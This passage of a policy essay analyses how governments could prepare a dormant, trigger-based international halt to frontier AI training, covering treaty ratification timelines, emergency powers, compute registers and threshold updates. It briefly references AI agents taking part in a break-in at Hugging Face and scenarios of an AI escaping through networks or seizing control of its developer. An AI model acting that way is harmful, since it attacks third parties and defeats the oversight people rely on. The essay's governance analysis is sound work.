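- Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, sometimes suddenly. The invention of the transformer alone saved about two years' worth.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) makes a similar case to the public, urging governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The Sanders bill would do the same within the United States.

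An immediate prohibition has no trigger, which removes the recognition delay R (1.5 to 3 months in the earlier comparison) and the risk that officials never agree the trigger has been met. But it could take effect only after states had negotiated the agreement, ratified it and passed laws to carry it out. Starting from nothing, that takes 14.5 months at the fastest speed and 75 months at the ordinary one. MIRI suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding restrictions in stages as political will grows.

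Supporters of a conditional treaty think states will later accept measures they refuse now. Carlsmith argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments with enough political will have made efforts on the necessary scale before. A conditional treaty would let states settle the terms before that change.

A government would also expect to lose less from a dormant halt than from a certain one. If it sees a 10% chance of the trigger ever being met, its expected loss is a tenth as large. A government that puts the chance at 90% would reduce its expected loss very little by making the halt conditional. A dormant halt is therefore most attractive to governments that doubt the danger, which would be hard to persuade to accept an immediate ban.

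The weak point is that states may not comply when the trigger comes. AI will probably be more valuable by then than it was when they signed, so they will give up more by stopping. The defence works only if fear has grown faster than the value of continuing. Governments' response to the Hugging Face attack is not encouraging, but that incident was far milder than most proposed triggers.

### The lead over other countries

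A country can lengthen W only to a limited extent by slowing AI alone, because another country might get ahead, and the warning ends when the first developer anywhere loses control. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A waiting period that delays American TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months fits within that lead, but if a cap delayed it by a year, about half of the delay would add nothing to W unless China slowed down too.

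China might slow down somewhat even without agreeing to. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and may also steal models and methods. If American progress slowed, these companies would have less to copy.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American research lead of a few months matters less than the roughly 9-to-1 American lead in computing power for AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could give up part of that advantage and still keep pace.

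These figures allow a rough check of Larsen and Dean's cap. Suppose both companies would otherwise put 64% of their computing power into capability research. The American company has 3.5 times as much computing power, so it could match its rival's research computing power with 64 / 3.5 = 18% of its own. At the proposed 15%, it would have slightly less computing power for research than the Chinese company, and its research would be roughly 10% slower, so its lead would shrink slowly. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips or if export controls failed, and either would make the lead shrink faster under the cap.

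Amodei gives a similar answer to the objection. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, and he supports three bills for that purpose. Mowshowitz agrees but considers the safety practices that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

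In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the analyst Anton Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and later resume from a worse position. He thinks pacing could avoid this, but he also thinks nobody has agreed on what pacing means, and that policymakers will choose a flawed version if no better one is ready.

A country or company could also limit its losses by making its pause conditional on what others do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops capability research, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. It would lose at most the ground its rivals gain before it resumes training. But it has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they are following, and Irving notes that companies seldom act on such evidence. Lifland would have the United States do something similar: pause AI research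 as soon as possible to show China it was serious, try very hard to negotiate an international deal, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it safely could.

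## Which steps must be finished before any trigger?

In the earlier comparison, a fully prepared government needed at most 4 months of warning. A government with a treaty but no domestic law needed up to 54 months, because it still had to take slow steps that it could have completed before the trigger.

| Step | Ordinary duration | Finished when | If unfinished at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | 24 months | governments have adopted wording for the trigger, the halt and the restart | diplomats negotiate while training continues |
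| Ratification by key states | 28 months | the treaty binds both the United States and China, with no waiting period left | either can lawfully keep training |
| Implementing legislation | 9 months | a named official can order a private company to stop | the company can refuse, and would probably win in court |
| Final rules | 41 months | the agency has published them and they wait only for the trigger | companies dispute which work must stop |
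| Funded body to judge the trigger | about 4 years | it has staff, access to models and an agreed standard of proof | institutes argue over whose finding counts |
| Register of large computing sites | 1–3 years | officials know where the chips are, who runs them and how to disconnect them | officials have to find the sites first |

The first four durations are the ordinary ones from the comparison, and the last two rest on only a few cases. Governments began setting up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in early 1993, and its inspectors made their first visits in June 1997. In September 2023 the EU adopted a directive that makes larger data centres report their energy use, with the first reports due a year later. The US Congress ordered a register of companies' real owners in January 2021, and it opened three years later. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American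 companies, so a finished register can later lose most of its contents.

Several of these steps can look finished when they are not. Amodei describes the state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws. Such laws give officials information about a model but don't let them stop its training. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to require tests for loss of control and automated research. Those tests could supply evidence for a trigger, but someone would still need the power to act on it.

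Of the things a halt needs in place beforehand, the body that would judge whether the trigger has been met is probably the least developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for governing frontier AI covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Representative Sam Liccardo has proposed a bill that would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define the best safety practices for each kind of risk and identify the models that meet them. Companies would gain protection from liability under state law. The bill would give CAISI a legal mandate and regular experience in judging models, although following the best available practices does not prove that a model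 is safe. China would also have to accept CAISI's findings or have an equivalent body.

The main choice for the register is how small a site to include. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The EU directive covers data centres of 500 kilowatts or more. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so a site could hold about 380 of them, 24 times the proposed limit, without having to report. The agreement would combine sales records, power consumption, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers to find undeclared chips. That search could take much longer than collecting reports from companies that cooperate.

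### The steps that can take days

The finding, the order, the notification and the shutdown must come after the trigger, but preparation can shorten each to days or hours.

An institute can reach a finding in days if it is already testing the model and has decided how much evidence it needs. Without that preparation, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

An order can take effect at once if the power to issue it already exists. On 13 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as a model for AI regulation, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after one crashed in Ethiopia. But another had crashed off Indonesia more than four months earlier and the FAA had let the 737 MAX keep flying, so almost all the delay came from recognising the danger.

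Notification means telling other governments, the companies, their cloud providers and the power utilities. It takes hours if officials keep the contact details current, and they could use the channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments announced in September.

A 2025 Texas law offers a partial model for the shutdown. It requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets them be disconnected in a grid emergency. The law does not cover AI emergencies, and many data centres have backup generators, so a halt would need broader legal authority and someone on site. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest building limits into the chips themselves, for example by making them need a licence to run. Officials could then stop a cluster by not renewing its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues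 acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready to use, particularly those that need modified hardware.

### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the states agree to it separately. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains that provisional application normally creates a binding obligation and can begin on signature. Provisional application can also let a treaty's monitoring body start work. Britain and the EU signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it provisionally two days later.

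Syria used the same device for chemical weapons in 2013. The dates come mainly from the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013).

| Date in 2013 | Event | Days since attack |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | A chemical attack kills civilians near Damascus | 0 |
| 12 September | Syria gives notice that it will apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally | 22 |
| 14 September | Syria joins the convention; the US and Russia agree on a plan for its weapons | 24 |
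| 19 September | Syria submits details of its weapons and facilities | 29 |
| 27 September | The OPCW's council sets deadlines for destroying them | 37 |
| 1 October | Inspectors arrive in Damascus | 41 |
| 14 October | The convention enters into force for Syria | 54 |

Provisional application saved about a month. The convention had no clause allowing for it, but no member objected, and the council's decision stated that it set no precedent. The process was also fast for other reasons, including an American threat of air strikes and an inspectorate that already existed. The first team had 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff (OPCW, 2013).

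A state can usually end provisional application by notifying the other states that it does not intend to join the treaty, and this can take effect immediately. The International Law Commission stresses that provisional application is not a way to bypass domestic procedures. The United States provisionally applied a 1994 agreement on seabed mining for four years without Senate approval. But provisionally applying an AI treaty would not give American officials any new power over companies.

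### Changing a threshold without ratifying again

States can put technical details in an annex and agree on a faster way to change it. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose ships make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. This procedure is called tacit acceptance. IMO's *Conventions* reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Under the previous convention, which required two-thirds of members to accept each change, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect.

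The Montreal Protocol has a stronger rule. According to the United Nations text, members should try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can change the limits on chemicals already covered if it includes most developing members and most of the others. The change then binds every member, normally six months after formal notice. One set of changes, the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), entered into force just over eight months after it was agreed.

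If an AI treaty let states with half the world's computing power for AI block changes to its terms, the United States could probably block any change alone. Changes by majority vote could bind the United States against its will, and the Senate might refuse to ratify a treaty that allowed this. The proposed agreement on superintelligence would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, partly because fewer parties can change the terms more quickly.

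A new threshold might still not bind American companies automatically. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that exemptions agreed to by the Montreal Protocol's members were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress could avoid this problem by directing an agency to adopt each revised threshold within days.

### Rules that wait for the trigger

The Administrative Procedure Act sets a minimum delay between publishing a rule and putting it into effect, but no maximum. Congress can also make a law depend on a later event. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law whose effect depended on a finding by the president. An agency with the necessary statutory authority could therefore publish complete rules now and have them take effect when the treaty body finds the trigger has been met.

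In 1984, the Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, but the requirement would end if enough states passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. Too few did, so the requirement stayed.

Dormant statutes can last a long time. In 2005, South Dakota passed a ban on abortion that would apply only if the Supreme Court let states impose one. The court did so on 24 June 2022, and the ban took effect that day. Judges in Louisiana and Utah suspended similar laws within three days of the ruling.

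Courts often decline to review a rule that may never take effect, as one did in 1986 with a condition in the airbag rule. AI companies might therefore be unable to challenge a dormant halt rule until the trigger, when a court order suspending it would do the most damage. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing early challenges and setting a short deadline for courts to decide them.

### Emergency powers and executive agreements

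The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. On 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets. The order needed no new statute or rulemaking.

The Act applies to property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it fits a Chinese customer's use of an American data centre much better than an American company training a model on its own chips. Courts have also read it narrowly. Judges blocked Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not authorise tariffs. A president who used the Act to halt domestic training would take a serious legal risk.

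An executive agreement does not need 67 votes in the Senate. Congress can approve one by a simple majority in each house, or a president can make one under existing powers. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. Congress approved it by joint resolution, and it took effect 130 days after signature. Like the nuclear treaties, it is a closer precedent for AI than the Paris Agreement, but it limited only the governments' own weapons. An agreement made without Congress creates no new powers over companies, and the next president can abandon it.

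A president can also use emergency powers to carry out an executive agreement, which does not need Senate approval. In January 1981 the United States agreed with Iran to end lawsuits by American companies against the Iranian government and send the claims to an international tribunal. The president carried out the agreement partly under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Supreme Court upheld it that July. Such an agreement can therefore affect private companies if existing law gives the president enough authority.

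None of these devices reliably replaces a statute that lets an official stop a domestic training run. If Congress has time for only one step, passing that statute is probably the most useful.

### Counting back from late 2027 and 2035

The table works backward from two possible trigger dates, 1 December 2027 and 1 December 2035. It assumes that Congress starts on the statute once negotiators have agreed on the treaty text, and that ratification proceeds at the same time.

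| Latest date | 2027 trigger, ordinary speed | 2027 trigger, fast speed | 2035 trigger, ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations begin | October 2021 | mid-October 2026 | October 2029 |
| Text agreed, statute introduced | October 2023 | mid-July 2027 | October 2031 |
| Statute passed, rulemaking begins | July 2024 | September 2027 | July 2032 |
| Ratification begins | August 2025 | October 2027 | August 2033 |
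| Everything ready | December 2027 | December 2027 | December 2035 |

For a trigger in late 2027, every starting date in the ordinary column has passed. Even if a text were ready for signature in December 2026, ratification at the median speed would take until April 2029, 16 months too late. The fast schedule is also about seven weeks behind, though Congress could recover that time by working on the statute and rules during the negotiations. If talks began immediately, and negotiation and ratification matched the fastest precedents of 9 months and 2 months without a setback, the treaty would be ready in early November 2027, about four weeks before the trigger.

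An ordinary statute comes closer to fitting in the available time. If a member of Congress introduced a bill in early January 2027 and it took the median nine months, it would become law in early October. But that median covers only bills that passed. There would be no time for ordinary rulemaking, so the statute would have to identify the companies and the work it covered.

Internationally, that leaves executive or provisional measures, along with whatever companies do themselves. One possible schedule, working back from the trigger, is:

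1. In October and November 2027, both governments run exercises with an invented finding and correct what fails.
2. By September, officials have a register of the largest training sites, though not of every small one.
3. By June, the United States and China sign an executive agreement and begin applying its notification and inspection terms provisionally.
4. By March, each government names the body that will judge the trigger and starts testing models with it.
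5. In January, companies give a named executive or board committee the power to stop training after specified findings.

The companies can take their step without government action. Under the White House accord, each company should have a board committee by 31 January anyway, and could give that committee this power. But a company could later take the power away, and would be under the most pressure to do so if a rival kept training.

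A narrow agreement might take less time than this schedule allows. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986, governments took until 26 September to adopt a convention requiring them to notify each other of such accidents, and it entered into force a month later. Only three states had to join for it to take effect, and others could apply it provisionally. It was also much easier to accept than a halt, because states had to share information but did not have to close any reactors.

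The schedule depends on China's willingness to negotiate. In September 2026 China was calling the American companies' push for slower development a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers elsewhere were also struggling to agree. If neither situation changes, the companies' own measures may be the only ones ready by late 2027.

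A trigger in 2035 leaves enough time for every step. If negotiations began in January 2027 and each step took its usual time, everything would be ready by March 2033, 33 months early. Even if ratification took 51 months, as it did for the United States and China with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the date would move by only a month, because the statute and rules already take 50. But most of these durations are medians, so half of past cases took longer. The spare time would not help if a required state never ratified, as happened with the test-ban treaty.

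A later trigger would also make controls built into chips more practical. Suppose the world's total computing power for AI doubles every year and all new chips have such controls from the start of 2030. By the end of 2035, older chips would provide 1/2⁶, or less than 2%, of the total. If the trigger came in 2027, almost every chip would lack these controls, and officials would need inspectors and power switches instead.

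Governments can begin before they know which date is right. An executive agreement signed in 2027 could become the first stage of a treaty, and a register of the largest sites could later add others. The risk is that governments will treat these temporary measures as enough.

### What the companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare tools for slowing AI. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence.

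The signatories see a real risk that automated research will make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They think society may need more time, but that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. They therefore ask the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

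The statement calls for work required under both timetables, including the register, the body that judges whether the trigger has been met, and ways to check compliance. It does not call for a halt, name a trigger or set a deadline, so people who disagree about whether AI should slow down could all sign it. That probably helps explain the number of signatures, but it also limits what they prove, because a signatory who wants the option of slowing down may still oppose using it in 2027.

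Some signatories added conditions. Sutskever thinks that pacing will work only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A treaty that waits for years may have the wrong threshold when someone finally needs it. Suppose again that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. A threshold that is L months old is then too high by a factor of

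3^(L/12)

The table applies this to different ways of updating a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report the two proposed review schedules.

| Way of updating | Time between changes, or time one change takes | Threshold too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Review every couple of months, proposed by Heim and Koessler | 2 months | 1.2 times |
| Yearly meeting, proposed by Miotti and Wasil | 12 months | 3 times |
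| Montreal Protocol adjustment, with notice before and after the vote | at least 12 months | at least 3 times |
| Tacit acceptance at the IMO | 18–24 months | 5–9 times |
| New ratification at the median speed | 28 months | 13 times |

A threshold left unchanged from late 2026 to late 2035 would end up almost 20,000 times too high. Even with yearly reviews, some dangerous models would fall below the threshold unless drafters initially set it several times lower than seemed necessary.

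Reviewers also need a way to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests. If a new model matched the previous best with a third of the computing power, the reviewers would cut the threshold to a third. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A treaty could also schedule the cuts in advance, as the Montreal Protocol does with its limits on chlorofluorocarbons. The threshold would then fall unless states voted to keep it. A sudden advance could still overtake any schedule, so compute should probably not be the only trigger.

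### Support, staff and practice

Governments often neglect preparations they are not using. In October 2016 British officials tested their plans for an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which exposed serious weaknesses. Officials had not fixed many of these weaknesses when COVID-19 arrived, partly because preparing to leave the EU had taken staff away. But the exercise did lead to the draft bill that was the basis for the Coronavirus Act.

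A simple model shows how much regular checks matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some essential preparation lapses, for instance because a government cuts a budget, a court strikes down a rule or an institute loses access to models. If nobody checks, the chance that everything still works after n years is

0.9ⁿ

After eight years, the chance is 43%. If officials run an exercise every year and quickly fix the problems they find, the average chance rises to about 95%. Fixes that need a new law would take longer, so the real gain would be smaller.

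Exercises should include the parts most embarrassing to test, such as whether a company obeys an order on a weekend and whether Chinese and American officials accept the same evidence. Only the pause in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty is dormant, so its institutes would keep working before a trigger. Staff who regularly test models for audits would not have to learn the work afterward. For extra capacity, the treaty body could keep a list of former staff. In 2013 the OPCW's council allowed its secretariat to rehire inspectors whose terms had recently ended.

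Political support is harder to maintain than skill. In 1928 the British Parliament passed a law to fix the date of Easter, but the law needs a further order to take effect, and no government has ever made one. A dormant halt could also remain law after everyone had stopped intending to use it.

Fixed renewal dates would make leaders reconsider the treaty, but could also let it lapse. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which Finke considers perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on frontier AI, had a 15-year term. The United States and Russia extended a later agreement by five years shortly before it was due to expire, but Russia then suspended its participation, accusing the United States of not complying. An AI treaty could instead continue unless its members voted to end it, with a compulsory review every two or three years.

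### Choosing the wrong trigger

An early treaty may be designed for the wrong danger. If governments had agreed on one in 2023, they might have used training compute as its only criterion, which would not have singled out the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Drafters can reduce this risk by fixing the procedure in the treaty and listing the triggers in an annex. The annex could include dangerous capabilities, a measured acceleration of research and serious incidents, and let the treaty body act on any one of them. States want to know what they are agreeing to, so they might not join if the body could add any trigger. But if it could change only the numbers in existing triggers, it might miss a new kind of danger.

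Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten existing limits, but adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which each state must accept. They added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, in October 2016, and the United States ratified that amendment six years later. An AI treaty with the same division could update a compute threshold in about a year but might take several years to add an unforeseen trigger.

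A general clause could cover some of that gap. For example, it could require an immediate meeting, and perhaps a 30-day pause, if both the American and Chinese institutes saw a serious danger outside the listed triggers. The pause would give the governments time to decide what to do, and requiring both institutes to agree would prevent either country from using the pause against the other.

### Whether resilience is a better use of time

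Kapoor and his colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. This work includes fixing software, protecting power grids and preparing for engineered diseases. Much of it can begin without a treaty, an agreed trigger or China's consent, and it remains useful even if the warning never comes. OpenAI expects models around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's frontier models and become widely available. Halting the training of new frontier models would do little about the models people already have.

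Resilience can also help a halt succeed by lengthening the warning time. If computer networks were harder to break into, an escaped AI system would need longer to spread, so the point of no return would come later. An extra month could be enough for a government that needs four months to carry out a halt but expects only three months of warning.

But better defences may not be enough against AI that is more capable than the people maintaining them, and they help less if the AI has already gained control of the company that built it. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely would still want a way to stop training before it happens.

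Resilience work and preparation for a halt compete less than the objection suggests, because resilience mostly needs engineers, utilities and health agencies, while a halt mostly needs diplomats, lawyers and model testers. International inspection also need not be expensive. The OPCW, which inspects chemical plants around the world, costs its members roughly €80 million a year. The scarcest shared resource is probably political leaders' attention, which both projects need soon. Greg Brockman of OpenAI describes a limited "defenders window" in which AI can strengthen critical systems before powerful attacks become common. OpenAI sees a similar window for policy, so governments may not be able to finish one project before starting the other.
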